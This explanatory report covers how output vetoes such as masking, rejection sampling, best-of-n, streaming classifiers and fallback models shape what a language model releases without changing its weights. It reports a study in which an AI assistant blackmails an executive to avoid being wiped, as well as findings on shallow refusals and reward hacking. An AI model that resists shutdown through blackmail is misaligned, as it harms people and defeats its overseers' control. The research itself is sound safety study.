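# What a model learns about itself when its outputs are vetoed mid-generation

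## What is a mid-generation veto, and how could a model learn from one?

A mid-generation veto blocks part of a language model's output before the model has finished writing. The veto comes from outside the model, either from a fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden words, or from a classifier, a separate program (often an AI model) that labels text as allowed or disallowed. Developers use vetoes to keep output in a required format and to stop dangerous instructions from reaching users. They also use the same rules and classifiers to select answers for further training. In this report, the term also covers rejecting a complete answer.

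A veto determines what the reader gets, but it need not change the underlying model, meaning the model without the veto. While the veto is running, a model that produces the unwanted text as often as before can look identical to one that now produces less of it, because the filter removes the text either way. The difference appears only when someone switches the veto off or finds a way around it. The model may or may not be able to detect the interference, and its descriptions of its own behaviour may match the filtered text or the text it would otherwise have written. Both depend on how models generate text and how developers train them.

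### How a language model writes

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Ordinary software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less predictable.

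The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The network supplies the probabilities, and separate code samples a token from them. A veto can act between these two steps. Restricting the choice at that point is routine even without content filtering. For example, the sample code that Krishnamurthy reprints from nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, has an optional line that sets the score of every token outside the k most likely to minus infinity.

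Once a token is in the text, the model receives it as ordinary input. No label shows whether it was the model's most probable choice or whether the software erased something else first, although a model might still react to a token it had rated as very unlikely.

A model makes each new prediction from two sources of information, its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers in the network that determine how it turns input into probabilities. Training sets them, and they stay constant in ordinary use. The context is the text currently in the model's input: the user's request, any developer instructions, and whatever the model has written so far.

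Software also caches the model's internal states for earlier tokens to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step. Krishnamurthy explains that this works because the states at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so later tokens never alter them. When software discards a vetoed passage, it must delete the cached states along with the words, or later tokens could still draw on the passage. With both deleted, the model's next prediction is the same as if the passage had never existed.

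### How training changes the weights

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Krishnamurthy gives a range of 1 to 20 trillion tokens, taken from news articles, Wikipedia pages, blog posts and similar documents. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes fine-tuning on example answers as a per-token update that makes the model more likely to reproduce the features of the text it is shown. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Lambert notes that training on human preferences works on the whole response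 and also gives the model examples of responses to avoid. Imitation has no such examples. It can still make an unwanted answer rarer, because probabilities sum to one and raising some lowers others, but the update doesn't target that answer specifically.

### Three kinds of veto

Token masking is the narrowest form of veto. The software sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. OpenAI's logit bias setting is a close approximation. It lets a developer assign any token a number between −100 and 100, which OpenAI adds to the token's logit before sampling. A bias of −100 multiplies the token's weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which bans it in nearly all cases.

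In an example from OpenAI, the prompt is "Once upon a" and the developer bans the word "time", both with and without a leading space, since these are separate tokens. The model then continues "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the opening line of Poe's *The Raven*. The ban removed only one word, but the rest of the line changed because the model was now continuing a text that contained "midnight". Banning a word does not necessarily block the idea behind it. In another example, the developer bans "pot" from a recipe, and the model may write "saucepan" instead.

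A system can instead let the model write a passage, check it, and go back if the passage fails. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023) describes this as guided sampling, in which independent classifiers, sometimes called critics, read each new continuation and force the model to restart from an earlier point if they detect undesirable text. A critic judges several words or sentences at once, so it can respond to meaning, which a list of banned tokens cannot do. The drawback is that the system uses computing time on text it discards.

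The widest veto applies to finished answers. In rejection sampling, the system draws candidates from the model and discards each one that fails a test until one passes. In best-of-n, it draws n candidates and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. Best-of-n returns an answer even when all n candidates are poor, whereas rejection sampling may run for a long time if the model seldom produces an acceptable answer.

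### A streaming filter in a deployed product

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs classifiers that can stop an answer while the user is already reading it. This can happen because applications often stream text, displaying it as the model generates it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier detects a policy violation, the stream ends and the response carries the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as "cyber". The refusals continue until the application's developer removes or rephrases the turn that caused the refusal, or clears the conversation. Anthropic separately lists refusals that the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text and are not vetoes.

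Developers can also have the system pass a blocked request to a second Claude model, the fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, what happens to the unfinished text then depends on whether the application streams responses.

| Setting | What happens to the unfinished text | What the next model receives |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | The developer discards it | The conversation with the refused turn removed or reworded, or a new conversation |
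| Fallback, streaming | It stays in the response | The request and the unfinished text, which the fallback model continues |
| Fallback, not streaming | The system leaves it out of the response | The request alone |

In the streaming case, the fallback model receives only the visible text, not the first model's reasoning. This text serves as a prefill, which is text placed in a model's answer that the model did not generate. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* gives developers who program the retry themselves a similar choice between continuing the partial answer and resending the original request unchanged.

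The blocked model can later receive its own interrupted text as input. When the conversation continues, the developer sends back the earlier answer, including the text written before the handoff. For about an hour, the system tries to route further turns directly to the fallback model, but Anthropic warns that the system may try the original model again at any time. The original model would then receive an answer that it began and a different model finished.

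### Five routes from a veto to the model

In the simplest case, the model can't learn from a veto. Its weights stay fixed and the system erases the rejected text along with its cached states, so the next prediction uses the same weights and input as if the veto had never happened. This remains true however many times the model is vetoed.

A veto often leaves text in the context that affects later output. In OpenAI's example, the mask didn't change the weights, but it left the word "midnight" in the context, which altered everything the model wrote afterwards. A system can also tell the model about the rejection. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a classifier checks risky actions before they run, and the model receives each denial with an instruction to look for a safer path, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default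 in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. These effects last only as long as the text or the notice stays in the context, so a new conversation begins without them unless the developer copies the material across.

Training on accepted outputs changes the model's weights. In the procedure that Krishnamurthy calls rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model generates N answers to each prompt, a scorer rates them, and the developer trains the model to imitate the best one or the best few. Fine-tuning only on outputs that passed a filter is called accepted-only fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has a counterpart called screening, in which the developer drops flagged samples from the update. In both procedures, rejected answers affect the weights only indirectly, by being left out of training.

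A developer can also keep the rejected candidates and train on them. One way is a penalty, a lower reward for flagged samples, so that reinforcement learning pushes their probability down. Another is direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs made up of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt x. Krishnamurthy gives its loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

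L = −log σ( β [ log( P(y⁺ | x) / P(y⁻ | x) ) − log( P₀(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here P is the model in training, P₀ is a fixed reference copy, β is a constant that scales the comparison, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference copy does. The formula includes the rejected text, so the update carries specific information about what the filter blocked.

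Neither form of training happens automatically when a deployed filter fires, because someone has to store the outputs and train on them. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would keep business customers' traffic for 30 days and would not train new Claude models on it.

The remaining route is through documents about the filter. Developers publish descriptions of their safeguards, journalists report on them, and researchers test them. This produces the kinds of web pages that go into training data. A later model could learn from these pages that a filter exists and roughly what it blocks, even if no filter had ever acted on its own output. A model could know about a filter without being less likely to write what it blocks, and vice versa.

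### Disposition, and the test of removing the veto

Deciding whether a veto has changed a model requires a measure that the veto itself cannot affect. A model's disposition, or tendency, towards a kind of output is the probability that the underlying model would produce it in a given context if nothing were blocked. For a behaviour B and a context c, it is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that show the behaviour:

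D(B, c) = Σ P(y | c), over all answers y that show B

A perfect filter brings the observed frequency of B to zero whether D is 0.001 or 0.9, so counting outputs while the filter is running gives no information about D. Researchers can test whether anything else changed by removing the veto and measuring B again. If B appears as often as it did before the veto, the veto was only hiding it. If B appears less often, something in the model or its context has changed.

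In practice, researchers sample many answers with the veto off and count how many show the misbehaviour. Small samples can mislead when the behaviour is rare. A model that misbehaves in 1% of its answers has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 300 of them. Researchers also need a baseline for comparison, which can be the same model before training or a copy trained in the same way without the veto. If the suspected influence is text left in the context, they have to keep that text when they turn off the veto, or the test will remove the effect as well.

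OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a simple case, a feature that makes a model's output match a data format the developer has specified. OpenAI first trained the model to follow such formats, which brought its score on the company's benchmark to 93%. It then added a token mask, recomputed after every token, that blocks any continuation the format does not allow, and the score rose to 100%. The model still scores 93% without the mask, so the mask hid the remaining 7% failure rate without reducing it.

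Fable 5 is a higher-stakes case. Anthropic also released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of security organizations. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block Fable 5's responses outright, the model made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model at the time. Because the two have the same weights, comparing them isolates the filter's effect, though the comparison covers only what the model can do on request, not how often it would do it unasked. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and expected a similar level in Fable 5 because they are the same model.

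## What does a veto change if the model's weights stay fixed?

If the weights stay fixed, a veto changes which answers reach the reader and how often each one appears, but not the model's own probabilities for a given prompt. The difference between the released text and those probabilities depends on the filter's errors and on what the system does after a rejection. The system can start again, go back one token, pick the best of several answers or call another model, and these choices can produce very different text even with the same original model and the same rule.

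### The filtered distribution

Suppose a system draws a complete answer, tests it, and starts again from the prompt whenever the answer fails. Let p(y) be the probability that the underlying model gives answer y to the prompt, and A(y) the chance that the filter accepts y. The released answers then follow the filtered distribution

q(y) = p(y) A(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) A(y), over all answers y

Z is the overall acceptance rate. On average, the system needs 1/Z draws for each answer it releases.

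*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) analyses a strict filter, where A(y) is always 0 or 1. The distribution q is then the model's distribution conditioned on passing the filter. Any two permitted answers keep their relative odds, so if the model is three times as likely to write one as the other, readers will see it three times as often.

The distribution q is also the closest to p among those that never produce a forbidden answer. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over released answers, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. For a strict filter, it equals −log Z. With natural logarithms, a filter that rejects 10% of answers gives a divergence of 0.105, and one that rejects 99% gives 4.6. The second divergence is larger because the filter discards more answers, while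 the weights are the same in both cases.

Removing the filter sets A(y) to 1 for every answer, so Z equals 1 and q becomes p. The original tendency returns immediately and in full, however many answers the filter has rejected. Changing p itself would take training, such as repeated rounds of filtering and retraining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a rough real-world example, since it shares its underlying model with the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions the safeguards never hand over to another model, and performance is effectively the same as that of Mythos 5.

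### How much an imperfect filter lets through

Real filters miss some bad outputs and block some good ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are bad, and the filter misses 5% of the bad answers and blocks 1% of the good ones. Out of all the candidates:

- bad answers that pass: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005
- good answers that pass: 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891
- acceptance rate: Z = 0.005 + 0.891 = 0.896

About 0.56% of released answers are bad (0.005/0.896), while 10% of the answers the model produces are still bad. The filter rejects 10.4% of candidates, and about one in twelve of those is a good answer.

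The share of released answers that are bad depends on the model as well as the filter. If half of the model's answers were bad, 4.8% of the answers released by the same filter would be bad. Someone who knows how often the filter rejects answers and how often it errs can still infer how often the model produces bad answers.

The average can also be misleading if bad answers cluster on certain prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten always produces a bad answer and the others never do. The model's average is still 10%, but each attempt on the troublesome prompts has a 5% chance of passing the filter (assuming its errors are independent). With unlimited retries, a bad answer eventually passes on every troublesome prompt, so 10% of released answers are bad and the filter only delays them. If the system gives up after five attempts, about 23% of the troublesome prompts still end in a bad answer, or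 2.3% of all prompts. If it stops after a single rejection, the figure is 0.5% of all prompts.

### Masking a token and rejecting an answer give different results

Token masking may be faster than rejecting whole answers, and both guarantee that the output obeys the rule, but the two methods can produce permitted answers in very different proportions.

Suppose a model's answers consist of a first token and an ending. The first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. An allowed ending follows A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.9.

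| First token | Probability | Chance of an allowed ending | Both together | Share of released answers, restarting | Share of released answers, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9.1% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 90.9% | 10% |

A system that restarts from the prompt after each rejection discards nearly all the answers that begin with A, so only 9.1% of the released answers begin with A. A mask instead permits both tokens at the first step, because each can still lead to an allowed ending, and the model picks A 90% of the time. At the second step, the mask removes the forbidden endings, so the model has to pick an allowed one, however improbable.

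Resuming from the last good token gives the same result as masking. If the system has written A and the ending fails, it keeps A and draws new endings until one passes, which takes 100 draws on average. A therefore still starts 90% of the answers. The guided sampling in the previous section, in which a critic sends the model back to an earlier point, corrects the proportions in this example only if it goes back to before the choice between A and B.

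*Attention Meets Reachability*, by Alpay and Senturk (2026), gives the exact rule for a next token v after a partial answer u:

P(v | u, the answer passes) = p(v | u) × h(uv) / h(u)

Here h is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, will finish with an allowed answer. Masking uses p(v | u) but not h. Alpay and Senturk prove that the two methods agree at a given step only if every permitted token has the same chance of leading to an allowed finish. They also show that the KL divergence between the two methods at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the highest of these chances to the lowest. In the example the ratio is 90, so the limit is 4.5, and the actual divergence is 1.84.

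The distortion can appear even when the model has no preferences. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes five random binary digits under a rule that permits only 00000 and the sixteen strings beginning with 1. Conditioning on the rule gives each permitted string a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model writes 0 first half the time and the mask then forces the other four digits to be 0. Someone who saw only the masked output might conclude that the model strongly prefers zeros.

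### Correcting the distortion

Restarting gives the right proportions, but it can be very slow. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guaranteed limit on how many answers a system must reject before one passes. Changing the next-token probabilities to reproduce q exactly is not always practical either. Kim and colleagues prove that, assuming P ≠ NP as is standard, some fast models and fast filters together produce a distribution that no fast token-by-token model can match. In their construction, the model writes a hard puzzle and then a proposed solution, which the filter checks. To match q, a model would have to know whether each puzzle had a solution before writing a solution.

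*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, CARS, that keeps the restarts but avoids repeating mistakes. CARS stores each invalid beginning it finds and subtracts that beginning's probability from later draws. At each position it passes through, it also records every other token that would have broken the rule there. In one of the paper's examples, the rule allows only the digits 0 and 1 joined by single plus signs, and the model writes "0++". An older adaptive method records only this failure and removes about 0.09 of the probability of future rejections, while CARS removes about 0.63.

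In the A and B example, if each forbidden ending is a single token, one draw beginning with A would let CARS record all the forbidden endings after A. That leaves A with an allowed ending (probability 0.009), B with an allowed ending (0.09) and B with a forbidden one (0.01). The acceptance rate rises from 9.9% to about 91%, and A still starts 9.1% of the accepted answers. The sampling software stores what the system learned from its rejections. Deleting that record would return the acceptance rate to 9.9%, because the model's weights haven't changed.

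On realistic tasks, CARS greatly reduces rejections but doesn't eliminate them. Parys and colleagues used language models to write varied test files for the SQLite database program. In some cases, the older adaptive method still rejected more than 99% of candidates after 1,000 samples, while CARS reduced the rejection rate to 70–95% after 100 samples. Other methods gradually approach the correct distribution through repeated random adjustments. Parys and colleagues object that these methods offer no principled point at which to stop, and that their early samples can be badly skewed.

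Özgü and colleagues' tool, SHIM, accepts a small error in return for speed. It keeps the mask and multiplies each permitted token's probability by an estimate of h. With perfect estimates, the first-token weights in the example would be 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B, which are the correct proportions. A small separate predictor estimates h from the candidate token and the position in the grammar. It learns from 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each set of grammar rules, and the language model stays unchanged.

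Averaged over the grammars tested, the fuller versions of SHIM had a KL divergence from the correct distribution four to five times lower than plain masking, and took at most 1.25 times as long. In a small speed comparison, CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to produce its first valid answer. CARS is still better when the proportions must be exact, and its stored record saves more time as the number of samples grows.

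### Best-of-n

Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers, also leaves p unchanged. Its effect on the output grows with n. Researchers often used the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence between the returned answers and the model's ordinary ones. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far lower.

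Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the system gets closer to always returning the higher-scoring answer, so its divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit.

| n | Upper bound on the divergence | True divergence with two equally likely answers | Highest possible win rate |
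|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 94% |

Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate, which is how often a best-of-n answer beats a single ordinary answer on the same score, cannot exceed n/(n+1). The divergence formula is close to the true value when the scorer gives different answers different scores and each possible answer is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat one, as can happen with long texts. If the scorer only marks answers as pass or fail, the divergence cannot exceed −log Z, which is the divergence for a strict filter. If 90% of the model's answers pass, that limit is 0.105 for any n.

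Unlike a perfect rejection filter, best-of-n can still output bad answers if the model has a strong tendency to produce them. With a perfect scorer, the result is bad only if all n candidates are bad. If a model gives bad answers 10% of the time, best-of-4 returns a bad answer in 0.01% of cases. If it gives them 90% of the time, best-of-4 returns a bad answer in 66% of cases, and best-of-16 in 19%.

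With an imperfect scorer, rejection sampling on a given prompt has the same share of bad answers among those released, however many draws the system needs. But in best-of-n, a larger n also gives the system more chances to find an answer that the scorer overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Under the paper's assumptions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. In the harmful case, it rises and then falls while the scorer's ratings continue to improve.

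With enough draws, best-of-n can imitate training. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, compare it with the best result reinforcement learning could achieve within a fixed limit on KL divergence. For a simplified type of model and reward, they prove that the per-token difference between the two shrinks to zero as answers get longer. But the number of draws has to grow exponentially with length. With a limit of 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer would need about 22,000. The result matters for interpreting behaviour because a model with unchanged weights could produce text similar to that of a model retrained to score highly, but only the retrained model would keep producing it without the scorer.

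### Value-filtered decoding

A filter can also act before any bad text appears, by estimating how likely a partial answer is to end safely. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a partial answer as the probability that the model would finish it safely without interference. The model's disposition to finish unsafely from that point is one minus this value. At each step, the method permits only tokens that keep the value at or above a threshold c, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

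If the values are exact and at least one token always meets the threshold, the chance of a safe finish is at least c at every point the answer reaches. Under the same conditions, the chance of a safe answer to any prompt is at least as high as it would be without the filter, because removing low-value tokens cannot lower the average value.

This gives another result for the A and B example, if "safe" means having an allowed ending. The value is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so a threshold of 0.5 rules out A. Every released answer then begins with B, even though 0.9% of the model's unfiltered answers begin with A and would be allowed. A's share of released answers can be 90%, 9.1% or zero depending on the procedure, with the same model and the same definition of an allowed answer.

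Einbinder and colleagues call it an unnecessary intervention when the filter interrupts an answer that would have ended safely. For a single prompt on which the model is safe with probability s, their limit on how often this happens to safe answers is

c/(1−c) × (1−s)/s

For a model that is safe 90% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 interrupts at most 11% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 2.8%. The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe finish, (1−V)/V, where V is the current value. Among answers that end safely, these odds do not rise or fall on average as the text grows. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity has at most a one-in-k chance of ever reaching k times its starting level. For the value to drop from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds must rise ninefold, from 1/9 to 1, so the chance is at most 1/9. This bound is of little use for a model that is usually unsafe. In the A and B example,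 the starting chance of a safe finish, s, is 0.099, and a threshold of 0.5 gives a bound of 9.1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

In practice nobody knows the exact values, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to estimate them from the language model's internal states. Errors in the estimates can push unnecessary interventions past the intended limit. The researchers restore that limit by choosing the threshold using a separate set of safe answers. This does not restore the safety guarantee, which still depends on accurate values. Their software draws only a fixed number of candidate tokens at each step, and if all of them fail, it uses the one with the highest estimated value.

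In one comparison, the method raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF and from 76% to 93.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, two collections of test prompts. A rival method, which makes high-value tokens more probable without banning the rest, reached 90.5% and 79.5%. To achieve its gains, the first method used thresholds that allowed unnecessary interventions in 45% of safe answers on HH-RLHF and 85% on PKU-SafeRLHF. One model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both supplied the safety labels for training the value network and judged the final answers, so the judge may have missed the same kinds of harm as the filter.

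### Replacement by a second model

Rejection, masking and best-of-n all select from text that the underlying model could have written. If a system instead uses another model to generate the replacement, the output reflects the tendencies of both models.

Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026), in *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment*, describe a general version that works token by token. A large model that has had no fine-tuning proposes a token, and a rule accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, a small fine-tuned model draws the token instead. The probability that token v appears is

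p(v) × (1 − μ(v)) + R × s(v)

where μ(v) is the chance that the rule rejects v, R is the overall chance of a rejection, and s(v) is the small model's probability for v. The small model can draw the very token that the rule has just rejected, so this procedure does not guarantee that any particular token stays out.

The rules in this work are meant to produce more correct answers, so they respond to confidence rather than harm. In an earlier method called nudging, the small model takes over whenever the large model's most probable token falls below a set probability. Hammal and colleagues object that low probability can mean there are several good ways to say something. A model about to give an example might split its probability between "like" and "such as", although either would do. Their rule rejects the large model's token only if its probability is lower than that of the small model's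 top choice by more than a set margin.

On five tests of mathematics and common sense, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model without fine-tuning averaged 34.1%, and a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 48.2%. Combined under the new rule, the two models averaged 58.9%. The fine-tuned version of the large model scored 74.1%, so borrowing tokens recovered much of the benefit of fine-tuning. With Qwen 3 models, the new rule only matched the best earlier method. Both models' weights stay fixed throughout, so without the small model the large one would return to its original scores.

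Fable 5's fallback replaces the whole response with one from a second model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, that model is currently Opus 5 for requests in biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for those involving offensive hacking techniques. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it.

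This replacement affects what a test of the product measures. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing software exploits, while Fable 5, with its classifiers and fallback running, scores about the same as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score on those tasks therefore largely measures Opus 4.8, and a tester who did not know about the switch would badly underestimate the underlying model.

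## Does vetoed content return later in the same answer?

Vetoed content often returns, because deleting a passage doesn't remove what led the model to write it. Suppose a model reads some emails and writes that it could use information in them to threaten someone. A veto can remove that sentence, but the emails remain in the context, and the model may reach the same idea again a few sentences later. It may even have formed the plan before writing its first token.

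The text that survives a veto can also lead the answer away from the vetoed content. A model that has just written "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse, even if it would otherwise have complied.

### How many removals an idea survives

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to keep an idea out of an answer. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, in a fictional scenario adapted from earlier Anthropic research. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that the company will wipe Alex at 5 pm, that only an executive named Kyle can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing him.

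The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and two Qwen models, collecting from each 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail. For each sentence, they deleted that sentence and everything after it, then had the model write the rest again 100 times. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. They measured a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the outcomes when the model replaced it with something different in meaning and the outcomes when it was present.

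By this measure, every kind of sentence seemed about equally important. But a crucial sentence can look unimportant if the model simply writes it again further down. The researchers therefore removed the idea each time it came back:

1. Resample the text from the position of the target sentence.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the score, move to the new sentence and resample from there.
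4. If nothing is similar enough, stop.

The final count is the resilience score. The threshold for "similar enough" is the median similarity between sentences, which is lenient enough that a loosely related sentence can count as a return. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of sentences than as literal counts.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. The researchers recalculated importance using only the continuations in which the idea never came back. Fully removing self-preservation statements changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50%, that is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points.

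Key planning statements, such as one to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, were much harder to remove, and removing them completely had a large effect. A filter that deleted every mention of survival would therefore make the reasoning look better but leave blackmail about as common. To prevent the blackmail, the filter would have to delete the plan each time the model returned to it.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the survival statements look more like rationalizations than causes of the blackmail. They caution that the experiment examined only written text, so the model's internal states could still contain a motive. The results come from one scenario, and other kinds of plans may be easier or harder to remove.

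### Resampling and handwritten replacements

A system can replace vetoed text with its own or let the model try again. Macar and colleagues compared these approaches by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in a different context. For resampling, the model generated several candidates from the text so far, and the researchers selected those with the intended meaning.

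The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The researchers also examined the text immediately around each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. They repeated this part of the test on math problems.

| Task | Ignored, handwritten | Ignored, resampled | Plan changed, handwritten | Plan changed, resampled |
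|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the two methods changed the immediate plan almost equally often but had very different effects on the final decision. The model could react to a handwritten doubt and still return to its original plan. In mathematics, models ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on the surrounding text than a change of strategy does.

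Resampling's advantage may partly come from how the researchers chose the sentences. A model that readily produces a doubt at some point in its reasoning may already be close to changing its mind there. But insertions that an AI agent wrote using the model's own token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones. Whether a model can tell that someone else wrote the inserted sentence is a separate question.

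### Text that outlasts its cause

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* shows how the remaining text can preserve an influence after its source is gone. The researchers gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

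They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues also found that the word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

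When a filter removes only the passage a classifier flags, it may leave behind many earlier sentences that look harmless on their own but were influenced by whatever produced that passage. Deleting more of the earlier text would remove more of that influence but also discard more usable text.

### The first few words of a refusal

The opening of an answer can affect the rest especially strongly. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama-2 and early Gemma models. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

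The researchers then took base models, which had received no safety training, started their answers with a refusal, and let the models write the rest.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A few words of refusal hid most of the models' tendency to comply, because in ordinary writing full instructions seldom follow a refusal.

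Qi and colleagues argue that safety training had used this shortcut. When they compared safety-trained models with their base versions on harmful answers, the next-token probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later. Making the first harmful token nearly impossible makes the whole harmful answer nearly impossible, even if later probabilities don't change. But if a model gets past the opening without refusing, there is much less to stop it from continuing.

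The training data helps explain the pattern. People who write example answers do not normally start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful beginnings from which it could learn to recover. Qi and colleagues showed that training on such recoveries could extend the safety effect deeper into the answer.

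More recent work finds the same pattern. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, report that safety training changes early positions in a response most and later ones very little. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard direct preference optimization. The difference extended well past the opening. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method.

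### Models trained to veto themselves

A model that continues a harmful answer may still have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signs of harmfulness in a model's internal states become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but only show up clearly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Several research groups have trained models to use such information to reject part of their own output.

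Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special token, RESET, after starting an unsafe answer. The software then hides everything up to and including that token from the user, but the model still has the rejected text in its context while it writes the new answer.

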